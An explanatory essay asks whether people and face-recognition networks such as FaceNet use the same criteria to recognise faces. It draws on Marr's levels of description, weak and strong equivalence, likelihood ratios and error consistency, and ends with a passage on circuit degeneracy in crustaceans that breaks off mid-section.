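# Do People and Learned Systems Use the Same Criteria to Recognise Faces?

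## What does it mean to use the same criteria to recognise a face?

Face recognition is the task of identifying a person by their face. People do it every day, and computers have also done it well since the 2010s, using deep neural networks. These programs perform many simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, and their numerical settings come from training on examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Any system that gets its behaviour from examples in this way is a *learned system*. A *face network* is a deep neural network trained to tell whose face is in an image. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use such networks as models of human vision, so they have a reason to ask whether a network that gives the same answers as a person relies on the same aspects of the face. Philosophers of mind have long asked a more general form of that question, about any two systems that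 behave alike but are made of different materials.

Suppose a person looks at two photographs of a woman, one taken in sunlight as she faces the camera and the other indoors with her head turned, and correctly says that both show Anna. A face recognition network processes the same two images and returns the same answer. Whether the person and the network used the same criteria depends on what "criteria" means, and the possible meanings are easier to see once we know what each did with the photographs.

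### How a face network reaches its answer

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. The network turns this grid into a much shorter list of numbers, the *embedding*, and compares faces by comparing their embeddings. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a network built at Google whose embeddings held 128 numbers each. Its smallest input images, at 96 by 96 pixels with three colour values per pixel, held 27,648 numbers. Training determined what information the 128 numbers held, and nobody assigned any of them a meaning such as "width of the nose".

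The training material consists of labelled photographs, that is, photographs with a tag for the person they show. Schroff and colleagues used between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people. Their method works on three images at a time: an anchor, a second image of the same person, and an image of somebody else. The network's settings start out random, so at first the embeddings have nothing to do with identity. The training procedure then adjusts the settings, over and over, to bring the anchor closer to the image of the same person than to the image of the other person, by at least a fixed margin. If d stands for the squared distance between two embeddings, the quantity to reduce for each triple is

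loss = max(0, d(anchor, same person) − d(anchor, other person) + 0.2)

where 0.2 is the margin. A triple that already meets the margin has a loss of zero and teaches the network nothing, so the team looked for other people's images whose embeddings lay awkwardly close to the anchor. Some earlier face networks learned by a different route. Their makers trained them to sort photographs among a fixed list of known people and then took the numbers in an inner layer as the embedding. Either way the aim is an embedding that also works for people outside the training set, and the Google team tested theirs on about a million images of such people.

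An example with two numbers in place of 128 shows the comparison itself. Let the first photograph of Anna have the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the second (0.6, 0.8). Both lists have length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and FaceNet imposes the same condition on its own embeddings. The *cosine similarity* of two such lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

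The highest possible score is 1. If the threshold for "same person" is 0.9, a score of 0.96 counts as a match. FaceNet uses squared distance, whereas this example uses cosine similarity. For lists scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine (here 0.08), so both measures rank pairs of faces in the same order.

A photograph of another woman, Beth, has the embedding (0.28, 0.96). It scores 0.80 against the first photograph of Anna, and the network correctly returns "different". It scores 0.936 against the second, which passes the threshold, so the network wrongly returns "same". This error is called a *false accept*. An engineer could remove it by raising the threshold to 0.95, which would keep the match between Anna's two photographs but reject any further photograph of Anna that scored 0.94 against them. The other remedy is more training. With Anna's second photograph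 as the anchor, her first as the image of the same person and Beth's as the image of a different person, the loss is 0.08 − 0.128 + 0.2 = 0.152. Because the loss is above zero, training on that triple would tend to pull Anna's two embeddings together and push Beth's away.

This arithmetic is ordinary, and it works well. FaceNet scored a then-record 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face photographs for testing such systems.

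### What a person does

We can describe the human process only in rougher outline. Receptor cells in the eye turn light from the photograph into nerve signals, which the visual areas of the brain process. If the viewer knows Anna, this activity connects with something stored in memory, the face feels familiar, and facts about her come to mind, with her name perhaps a moment later. A viewer who has never met Anna has no such memory and can only compare one picture with the other. Schroff and colleagues make the same distinction for machines, where *verification* is deciding whether two images show the same person and *recognition* is deciding who the person is. A fair comparison has to give people and machines the same task.

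When asked how they recognised a face, people may mention the eyes or the smile. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that people rely on far more than such answers mention. Almost any description someone can give of a friend would fit millions of other people, yet they could pick the friend out from all of them at a glance. Polanyi noted that the British police kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but could treat the result only as one clue among others. He also described how the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of the man walking about.

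These examples are illustrations, not measurements, and the story about Fuchs may show only that a still picture leaves out things that people use. Polanyi had firmer support from an experiment on nonsense syllables. Subjects received an electric shock after certain syllables and came to expect it when those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong ones when questioned. People can therefore be wrong about what they respond to, as well as unable to put it into words, so asking them is not a reliable way to find out their criteria. The problem with the network is different, because anyone with access can read every number in it, but the numbers are not labelled.

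### Five senses of "same criteria"

In one sense, a criterion is a **standard of correctness**. Whether the two photographs show the same woman determines which answer is right. A person and a network can both be judged by this standard even if they work in completely different ways and disagree. The standard is also distinct from any rule for reaching an answer. If photographs 1 and 2 show the same woman, and 2 and 3 do, then 1 and 3 must as well, but a similarity threshold can match the first two pairs and not the third. At a threshold of 0.9, the network matches Anna's first photograph with her second, and her second with Beth's, but not her first with Beth's. Those three answers cannot all be true.

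A criterion can also be a **decision threshold**, the degree of likeness at which a system switches from "different" to "same". Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals use "criterion" in this sense. Thresholds from different systems cannot be compared directly, because different embeddings spread faces out differently. Schroff and colleagues illustrate FaceNet with a threshold of 1.1 in squared distance, which is a cosine of 0.45. That is half the 0.9 in the example with Anna, but it does not show that FaceNet is more lenient. The useful comparison is between error rates, meaning how often a system accepts pairs of different people and how often it rejects pairs of the same person. Error rates can also be measured for people, whose thresholds cannot be observed directly.

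In everyday talk, "criteria" most often means **cues**, the things somebody went by. A cue is a property of an image that, when altered, changes a person's or learned system's answer. If thickening the eyebrows in a picture of Anna makes a viewer say "that isn't her", then eyebrow thickness is a cue for that viewer, whether or not the viewer mentions it.

Two systems could use the same cues but follow different procedures. For example, both might rely on the eyebrows and the jaw, but one might check them in turn and stop at the first mismatch, while the other combines them into a single score.

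Finally, "the same criteria" could mean the same **physical process**. People's nerve cells exchange electrical and chemical signals, while learned systems run on transistors that switch. In this sense, people and learned systems would need the same kind of machinery to use the same criteria.

### Levels of description and two kinds of equivalence

Much of cognitive science's vocabulary for these distinctions goes back to *Vision* (1982), by the vision scientist David Marr. Marr held that fully understanding any device that processes information means understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

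The top level, the *computational theory*, covers what the device does and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods makes no difference, that splitting them into two piles doesn't change the total, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition. The middle level, *representation and algorithm*, covers how the device does it. A register might store numbers as decimal digits and add from the right, carrying when a column exceeds 9, or it might store them in binary and reach the same total by different steps. The bottom level, the *hardware implementation*, covers the parts that carry out the steps. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, but with a brain instead of wires and transistors.

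For a face network, the top level is the task of deciding whether two images show the same person despite changes in light and pose. The middle level contains the embedding, the similarity score and the threshold, and the bottom level contains the chips. The number of levels is partly a matter of taste. Marr and Poggio's earlier paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, describes four, with an extra one for the point at which an algorithm is tied to particular mechanisms.

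Marr also thought that different kinds of evidence bear on different levels. Recordings from nerve cells bear mainly on the hardware, and he urged extreme caution in reasoning from them to the algorithm. Careful measurements of what people see under varied conditions bear more directly on the algorithm, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or lack information they need. Such evidence persuaded Marr and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use the first algorithm they devised for stereo vision. They kept the theory of what stereo vision computes and devised a second algorithm, which did better.

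The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn also proposed a scheme with three levels, which he called physical, symbolic and knowledge. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, finds it strikingly similar to Marr's. Pylyshyn's main concern was that a program can imitate what people do without explaining how they do it. His *What is Cognitive Science?* points out that computers routinely do arithmetic in binary, with special operations that no schoolchild learns, so a program that gets every sum right may reveal nothing about how people add.

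The distinction between weak and strong equivalence captures this. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also do so by the same procedure working on the same representations. The child may be strongly equivalent to the decimal register but is at most weakly equivalent to a binary one. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a contribution to an archived University of Southampton discussion, explains that strong equivalence requires the programs to match exactly, whatever the hardware. A brain and a computer could therefore be strongly equivalent, an idea close to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of.

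Whether two systems use the same procedure depends on how finely the procedure is described. Schroff and colleagues built networks to two designs, one with 140 million adjustable numbers and another with around 7 million. Both compute an embedding, measure a distance and apply a threshold, but they differ layer by layer. Pylyshyn thought that the right level of detail for describing the mind depends on its *cognitive architecture*, the set of basic operations from which it builds everything else. He called identifying that architecture the most fundamental problem in cognitive science. Until someone does, a claim of strong equivalence between a person and a network has to state the level of detail at which it is supposed to hold.

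### A rung between behaviour and algorithm

In *Degrees of Algorithmic Equivalence between the Brain and its DNN Models*, Schyns, Snoek and Daube (2022) adapted these ideas to deep neural networks (DNNs). They proposed three degrees of equivalence, each stricter than the one before. The first, which is the one researchers usually test, requires that the network's responses match those of people, either in behaviour or in brain activity. The second requires that the same features of the stimulus produce those responses. The third requires that the same algorithm process the shared features. According to *Researchers propose a roadmap* (University of Glasgow, 2022), which uses faces as the example, researchers must first show that the brain and the network recognise a face by the same facial features, and then that both process those features through the same steps.

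The second degree is the new element, but it is closely related to weak equivalence. A cue is a property that changes the answer when it is altered, so two systems that gave the same answer to every possible image, including edited ones, would have to share their cues. But nobody can test every possible image, and two systems may agree about a whole album of ordinary snapshots yet disagree as soon as someone edits the eyebrows. In practice, researchers therefore need separate experiments to test whether the systems share cues.

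Which of Marr's levels the criteria belong to is debatable. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior in understandable functional features*, Daube and colleagues (2021) treat the search for particular facial information as part of the task, which puts it at the top level. It could equally go at the middle level, since choosing a representation means choosing what information to make explicit. The table follows Daube and colleagues here; its other entries are less contentious.

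| Sense of "same criteria" | Level in Marr | Weak or strong equivalence | Degree in Schyns, Snoek and Daube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of correctness | Computational theory | Requires neither; systems that share it can still disagree | None |
| Decision threshold | Algorithm, although it shows in the error rates | Affects weak equivalence, since it changes outputs | Bears on the first |
| Cues | Computational theory | Follows from weak equivalence only if the inputs include altered images | Second |
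| Procedure | Representation and algorithm | What strong equivalence adds to weak | Third |
| Physical process | Hardware implementation | Requires neither | None |

Two systems can use the same criteria in the sense given in one row without doing so in the senses given above it. For example, two copies of the network that compared Anna with Beth could run on identical chips, one with a threshold of 0.9 and the other with a threshold of 0.95. They would compute the same embeddings by the same steps and give every pair of photographs the same score. But they would give opposite answers about Beth and the second photograph of Anna, so they would not be even weakly equivalent.

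## Why does matching behaviour not establish a matching mechanism?

The easiest thing to find out about a person and a face network is whether their answers agree. When they do, it is tempting to draw a conclusion about how each of them works:

- If two systems have the same mechanism, they give the same answers.
- These two systems give the same answers.
- Therefore they have the same mechanism.

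"Mechanism" here means whatever happens between the photograph and the answer, including the cues, the procedure and the physical parts. Even if sharing a mechanism would make people and a learned system behave alike, they could also behave alike while using different mechanisms. Similarly, rain makes a street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it rained, because a pipe may have burst. Treating the "then" part of an "if" sentence as proof of the "if" part is a mistake logicians call *affirming the consequent*.

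Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that the mistake is common in cognitive computational neuroscience, the field that uses computer models to explain how brains see, hear and think. One of their examples is a 2015 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which moved from a correlation between networks and brain activity to the claim that networks provide "a suitable computational basis" for vision in the brain. Let P be "the model correlates with human behaviour or brain data" and Q be "the model does what humans do". Guest and Martin first write the reasoning as

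P → Q; P; therefore Q.

In this form the argument is valid, so any fault must lie in the premise that if a model's answers correlate with people's, it uses the same mechanism. They doubt that anybody in the field would defend this premise if asked outright, because it also implies that a model with a different mechanism will not give answers that correlate with people's. Networks sometimes do things that no person does. For example, engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no change, yet a network classifies it as a gibbon. If this shows that the network uses a different mechanism, then by the premise its answers should not correlate with people's on ordinary photographs either. Researchers rely on the premise when a model succeeds, but they do not draw this conclusion when it fails. Instead, some say that the network needs different training or a different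 design, and others look for something human-like in the error.

Guest and Martin therefore reverse the premise, so that if a model does what people do (Q), it should correlate with human data (P). This is much easier to defend, but inferring Q from P is now the fallacy about the wet street. We can still infer that a model that does not correlate with human data does not do what people do. This inference needs some care, because two people who recognise faces in much the same way will still disagree about some photographs.

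One illustration uses two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other is digital. Anyone can tell the time from either clock, but opening one reveals nothing about the inside of the other.

### Two rules that agree on a whole album

Two systems can give the same answers about faces while relying on different features. Suppose that Anna always has thick eyebrows and a small scar on her chin, and that an album holds 50 photographs of her and 50 of other women, none of whom has either feature. One system answers "Anna" whenever the eyebrows are thick, and another does so whenever it finds the scar. Both get all 100 photographs right. If Anna then covers the scar with make-up and sits for 50 new photographs, the first system still answers "Anna" every time, but the second never does.

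A bigger album would not have helped. With 100,000 photographs in which the eyebrows and the scar always occur together, the two rules would still agree on every one. What separates them is a picture in which one feature is present without the other. Such pictures also separate two further rules, one that accepts either feature and one that demands both:

| Rule | Both visible | Scar covered | Eyebrows covered |
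|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | Anna | Anna | not Anna |
| Scar | Anna | not Anna | Anna |
| Either feature | Anna | Anna | Anna |
| Both features | Anna | not Anna | not Anna |

In the table, every rule gives the same answer for unaltered photographs, but no two rules give the same pattern of answers across the two edits.

Psychologists have met this problem in tests designed for people. In *The Cambridge Face Memory Test*, Duchaine and Nakayama (2006) wrote that the two widely used standardised tests of face recognition had serious shortcomings. One was the Benton Facial Recognition Test, in which the viewer has to find an unfamiliar person's face among several others. When Duchaine and Weidenfeld (2003) obscured the inner features of the Benton faces, most ordinary participants still achieved a typical score using only the hairline and eyebrows. In 2004 Duchaine and Nakayama reported that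 seven of 11 people with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, also scored in the typical range on the test.

Even a person who scores normally on the Benton test may not recognise faces in the normal way. But the 2003 result shows only that people can manage with the hairline and eyebrows when they have nothing else. They may well use the eyes, nose and mouth when those are visible.

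### How much a match is worth

Scientists seldom claim to have proved that two mechanisms are the same. They would more likely say, with good reason, that matching behaviour is evidence of it. Guest and Martin do not recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems, and they prefer papers that say a model "may" resemble the mind. But they also hold that a probabilistic version of the argument needs a premise that is true of the world. We can identify that premise by asking how likely a match would be if the mechanisms were different.

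The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network uses the same cues as people, and the rival is that it uses some particular set of different ones. On an easy test, with clear photographs of people who look nothing alike, a network that used the same cues might match the human answers with probability 0.95. A network that used different cues might match them with probability 0.90, because almost any cue will do. The likelihood ratio of a match is then

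0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06.

Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds we gave the hypothesis beforehand by this number. If we began at even odds, a match takes the probability of shared cues from 50% to about 51%. Now take a discriminating test, such as one with edited photographs, on which a network with different cues would match people only 10% of the time. The ratio becomes

0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5,

and the probability goes from 50% to about 90%. Someone who began as a sceptic, at 20%, would move to 21% after the easy test and 70% after the discriminating one.

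Forty-two independent easy tests would supply as much evidence as one discriminating test, but photographs from the same album are usually not independent. If Anna's scar is visible in one picture, it is visible in the next, and a network that relies on the scar will pass both tests for the same reason. Under both the eyebrow rule and the scar rule, the album gives a match with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the album provides no evidence for either rule over the other.

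A network's failure to match people can be more informative than a success. On the easy test, the probability of failure is 0.05 if the network shares people's cues and 0.10 if it doesn't, so a failure halves the odds of shared cues. On the discriminating test, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.90, so a failure divides the odds by 18.

These probabilities are invented. In real research, the denominator, which is how often a system using different cues would match people, is harder to estimate than the numerator because researchers must first think of what those cues might be. For example, a researcher who didn't suspect that the scar mattered would not think to cover it.

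### When the answers agree on everything

Editing photographs works because the eyebrow rule and the scar rule disagree about some possible picture. Other pairs of systems disagree about none.

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined two sets of grammatical rules for English, one in the old Latin style and one more streamlined. Both count exactly the same infinite set of sentences as correct. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the old rules and boys at another learn it from the new ones, and they all end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules *fit* every boy's speech, because both describe it accurately, but each set *guides* only the boys who learned it, because guiding means causing the speech as well as describing it.

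For Quine, a rule guides someone only if they know it and can state it. Face recognition would hardly ever meet that standard, because people can say little about the criteria they use. Quine knew that Noam Chomsky and other linguists wanted an intermediate category, rules that native speakers follow but cannot state. He did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could favour one set of unstated rules over another that yields the same sentences. The evidence would have to come from some observable disposition other than judging which sentences are correct, and he suggested the transformations and inferences that speakers are willing to make. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King says Chomsky is generally thought to have answered Quine adequately, but King disagrees. Whoever was right about grammar, it is fair to ask for the same kind of evidence from anyone who says that a network and a person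 follow the same unstated rule about faces.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a more extreme case. Two parties could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing the replies his Aunt Bertha would give, and storing the list in a machine. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

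Block uses *psychologism* for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. That dispute is about what intelligence is. Both sides can accept that the machine and Aunt Bertha would arrive at the same replies by different means, which is enough to show that matching behaviour does not establish a matching mechanism. Although Block held that processing matters to intelligence, he thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds worked differently from ours.

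Nobody could build Block's machine. He considered the objection that an hour's conversation might run to 100 sentences, each with 10^15 meaningful possibilities, which makes 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was arguing against a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is reasonable for his purpose, but whether a machine could be built matters here because the question is about actual networks. If each of the 27,648 colour values in FaceNet's smallest input images can take 256 levels, there are about 10^66,583 possible images, far too many for a network with at most 140 million adjustable numbers to store. FaceNet cannot be a lookup table for all of them, so it must use some regularity in faces. Block's machine gives no reason to doubt this, but it remains unclear which regularity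 the network uses and whether people use the same one.

### Times, intermediate steps and errors

Psychologists have long tried to infer the procedures people use from more than the answers they give. Following Pylyshyn, Dawson (2022) describes three sources of such evidence in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*: how difficult different problems are for a system, what states it passes through before reaching an answer, and what mistakes it makes.

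Reaction times, the usual measure of difficulty, can distinguish systems that always give the same answers. Suppose two systems recognise Anna by either her eyebrows or her scar. One checks the eyebrows first, and the scar only if the eyebrows aren't enough to identify her. The other starts with the scar. They give the same answer to every possible picture, so no edit to a picture will make their answers differ. But if each check takes 50 milliseconds, then with the eyebrows covered the first system needs 100 milliseconds to recognise Anna and the second needs 50. Covering the scar reverses the times.

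Saul Sternberg used this kind of reasoning in the 1960s. His participants memorised a short list and then said whether a test item was on it. They could have searched the list in order and stopped when they found the item, or they could have always searched to the end. Both procedures give the same correct answers, but they should differ in timing. If people stop when they find the item, they check about half the list when the answer is "yes" and all of it when the answer is "no", so each extra item on the list should add half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". If they always search to the end, each extra item should add the same time to both. Sternberg's participants showed the second pattern, which he took as evidence that they searched the whole list.

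Comparing processing times is awkward with face networks, because a network like FaceNet does the same amount of arithmetic for every image, however hard the image is for people. A researcher can use another measure, such as the distance between the similarity score and the threshold, but then has to assume that it corresponds to human response time.

Dawson illustrates the comparison of intermediate states with work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who asked people to think aloud while they solved puzzles. In one puzzle, each letter stands for a digit, D is 5, and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Newell and Simon drew a graph of 238 successive states of knowledge from one person's remarks, then wrote a program of 14 rules whose own states accounted for about 80% of the graph. Matching those states is a far more demanding test than getting the sum right. People can't narrate how they recognise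 a face, so evidence of their intermediate states has to come from brain recordings.

Errors are easier to collect for both people and networks. In a 1986 study of briefly seen letters, Dawson and Harshman found that people mistook E for F or L more often than the reverse. This makes sense if people build a letter from its strokes and sometimes miss one, since an E without its bottom stroke is an F. A rival theory that predicted only how often people make mistakes would not explain this asymmetry.

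But reaction times and errors are still behaviour, so a system with a different mechanism could reproduce them. Block's programmers could store a delay and some of Aunt Bertha's typing mistakes with every reply. The psychologist Dominic Massaro, whom Guest and Martin quote, pointed out in 1988 that a single neural network model can simulate results that imply mutually exclusive psychological processes. Richer measurements still help because fewer of the wrong mechanisms will happen to match them, which makes the denominator of the likelihood ratio smaller.

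### Do two systems fail on the same photographs?

When two systems are both accurate, they are bound to agree most of the time. Comparing them therefore requires some allowance for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Cohen's kappa*, an old statistic for measuring agreement between two judges, makes that allowance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used it in 2020 to compare people with image-recognition networks, and called the result *error consistency*. It is

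kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where the two systems "agree" on a photograph if both get it right or both get it wrong.

Suppose that a person and a network each name 90 out of 100 photographs correctly. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, both would be right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance agreement is therefore 0.82. If they actually agree on 90 photographs, then

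kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

Each system made 10 errors on the 100 photographs. They agreed on 90, which means that both failed on the same 5 photographs and each failed alone on another 5. By chance, we would expect one shared failure. If they had failed on the same 10 photographs, kappa would be 1. If they had shared only one failure, kappa would be 0, although raw agreement would still be 82%.

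A kappa of 0.44 shows that the errors are linked, but the link need not be a shared cue. The 5 photographs on which both failed may have been too dark or blurred for any method. Kappa also counts two errors on the same photograph as agreement, even if the person mistakes Anna for Beth and the network mistakes her for somebody else. It is useful to compare this kappa with the kappa between two people who see the same photographs, which indicates how consistent errors are between viewers of the same kind. The test must also produce enough errors to compare. At FaceNet's accuracy of 99.63% on its standard collection, 10,000 pairs of photographs would yield only 37 errors, so a harder test is needed.

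### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (October 2025), Avitan and Golan tested the natural assumption that, of several networks, the one that best predicts a large set of human data is the most like people. They used a method called *model recovery*, in which they generated artificial "human" answers from a known network and checked whether the usual analysis would identify that network as the source.

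Avitan and Golan used 1,854 photographs of objects, not faces, for which an earlier project had collected 4.7 million human judgements. In each trial a person saw three images and chose the odd one out. A network can do the same task by scoring the similarity of each pair and choosing the image outside the most similar pair. To turn the similarities into probabilities, Avitan and Golan divide each one by a number T and raise e (about 2.718) to the result, which gives the pair's weight. The probability that the network chooses an image is the weight of the pair formed by the other two, divided by the sum of all three weights. A larger T makes the choices more random. Suppose images b and c have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 1. With T at 1, the weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72, so the network chooses image a about 58% of the time. With T at 0.5, it chooses a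 about 79% of the time.

Researchers usually adjust a network's similarities by applying a linear transformation, which replaces each number in the network's internal list with a weighted sum of all the numbers in the list. They choose the weights that best predict the human choices. Avitan and Golan did this for 20 vision networks with 4.5 million of the human judgements. They then adjusted T so that the artificial answers would be as variable as real ones. In a separate experiment, 30 people had judged the same 1,000 triplets, and the majority choice of 29 of them predicted the remaining person's answer only 67.8% of the time. That figure served as the *noise ceiling*, the best score a model could reach given how much people vary.

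Each of the 20 networks then served in turn as the source of the artificial answers. All 20, including the source, had their weights fitted afresh to those answers, and the winner was the network that best predicted answers about new images. Each source was tested 30 times at each of 18 data set sizes, giving 600 simulated experiments per size. Random guessing would identify the source 5% of the time.

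With a few thousand triplets, the analysis identified the right network in fewer than 20% of the simulations. Accuracy was still below 50% with about 100,000 triplets, which the study treats as typical of a small-scale experiment, and had levelled off below 80% at 4.2 million. The mistakes were systematic, as the analysis repeatedly chose one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, for data that other networks had produced. In a version of the study with 30 networks, the analysis correctly identified the source's broader type of training (with labelled examples, without labels, or by matching images to text) only 73.7% of the time, even with the largest data set.

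A large part of the explanation is that fitted weights can adjust a network with quite different similarities to the data, which makes the wrong network more likely to match. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not solve the problem. Restricting the weights made the source easier to identify but made the networks worse at predicting real people. On the real human data, the most flexible fitting brought several networks close to the noise ceiling, and none did significantly better than all the others.

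The exact percentages depend on these 20 networks and this task, and Avitan and Golan caution that they cannot infer from them how severe the problem is for recordings of brain activity. They recommend testing with images for which the models make different predictions, and limiting how much a model can be adjusted to fit the data. Their simulations were also easier than real research in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidates. When the data come from people, none of the candidates is the human visual system, so even a method that always identified the source in simulation could only rank the networks included in the comparison.

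## Do molecular and electrical differences between brains rule out shared criteria?

A sceptic might say that we don't need tests to find out whether a person and a face network work in the same way, because we already know how differently they are built. The argument would run like this:

1. Any two human brains differ in their ion channels, in the strengths of their synapses and in when their cells fire.
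2. A face network differs from both brains far more than they differ from each other.
3. Therefore, when a person and a network agree about a face, their agreement does not show that they use the same criteria.

If "criteria" means the physical process, the conclusion is true but not very interesting, since nobody disputes that transistors differ from nerve cells. If it means cues or procedures, the argument matters more but has a gap, because its premises are only about physical parts. A strong version fills the gap by claiming that any physical difference prevents two systems from sharing criteria. A weaker version claims only that physical likeness is part of our reason for thinking that two people share them. How good either version is depends on how much the physical differences affect what a brain does.

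An *ion channel* is a protein that forms a pore in a nerve cell's membrane and lets through charged atoms such as sodium or potassium. This flow changes the cell's voltage, and when the voltage rises far enough, the cell fires a brief electrical pulse. A *synapse* is a junction where one cell's firing makes another cell more or less likely to fire. *Conductance* measures how easily current passes, so a cell with more open channels of a given type has a higher conductance for that type. The strength of a synapse is also a conductance.

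### Twenty million versions of one small circuit

Nobody can measure every channel and synapse in a human brain, so much of the evidence on this question comes from smaller circuits. Researchers often study the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. It produces the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three kinds of cell fire bursts of pulses in a fixed order, repeating about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters.

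In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how precisely the parts of this circuit have to be set. They used a simplified model with three cells and seven synapses. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero up to a level that holds the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed, which gives 135,000 combinations. The three cells had five, five and six versions, which gives 150 combinations. The team simulated all 135,000 × 150 = 20,250,000 possible circuits.

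About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the team measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters and required each circuit to be within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on every feature. The cycle, for example, had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and across them six of the seven synapses took every strength from the weakest to the strongest. Two of these circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms even though the conductances the team compared differed at least threefold.

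Two standard deviations may be too generous, so the team picked out single circuits and looked for others within 10% of them on all 15 measurements. One search found 633 circuits, and most of the synapse strengths still covered the whole range across them.

When differently built circuits produce the same activity, biologists call it *degeneracy*. Most combinations of parts still don't work. Almost 98% of the simulated circuits failed the strict test, and one synapse had to be weak in nearly every successful circuit. Some circuits with identical synapses had very different rhythms because their cells differed. The size of a physical difference is therefore a poor guide to its effect, since a threefold change in many parts may leave the rhythm unchanged while a change in one part may destroy it.

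### Do real animals vary this much?

Simulating circuits that work does not show which of them lobsters have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can adequately show how animals are built. After reviewing the experimental and theoretical evidence, they concluded that the last word "has not yet been spoken". Prinz and her colleagues had called their own model only semi-realistic. They also noted that a real circuit has to keep working when chemicals in the body alter its cells and synapses, which might rule out some of the circuits that passed their test.

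Measurements in real animals address part of the objection. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the quantities important to the crustacean circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals. This variation is large, but the non-zero synapse strengths in the simulation varied by a factor of more than 30, so real circuits may well occupy only part of the range the simulation allowed.

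Some of this variation could be measurement error. The crab's circuit makes it possible to check, because each crab has two cells of a type called PD. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* describes measurements of how strongly these cells express the gene for one ion channel. Expression differed three- to fourfold between crabs, but the two cells within each crab matched closely. Random error would have made those two cells differ as well, so most of the difference between crabs must be real.

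The differences also follow a pattern. According to *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, levels of the molecules that carry the instructions for making ion channels vary up to fivefold across cells, but the levels for certain pairs of channels rise and fall together. Suppose one crab's cell has 100 units of one channel and 50 of another, and a second crab's cell has 300 and 150. The second cell has three times as much of each, but the ratio is the same. If the ratio shapes the firing, the cells are alike in that respect, even though an observer who compared only the amounts would find them very different.

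Work on leeches shows that some physical differences do affect behaviour. Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues (2019), in *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, used recordings from six leeches, each of which coordinated its heartbeat with slightly different timing. In their simulations, the relative strengths of certain synapses had to differ between leeches to reproduce each animal's timing. The cells' conductances did not have to differ, and changing them could not make up for the wrong synaptic strengths. The team could not measure those conductances in the same six animals, so the real cells may still have varied. Premise 1 of the sceptic's argument does not distinguish between differences that explain something about the individual, as the synaptic ones did in the simulations, and differences that need not matter, such as those in conductance.

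### What happens when the circuit gets too hot

Circuits that work alike in normal conditions can break down in different ways. The crab *Cancer borealis* lives with daily temperature swings between 8 and 24°C. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the cells that set the pace of the crab's pyloric rhythm and warmed them from 7 to 31°C. At moderate temperatures, the isolated cells sped up as they warmed, as the intact circuit does. Above 23°C, some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, apparently in two distinct ways.

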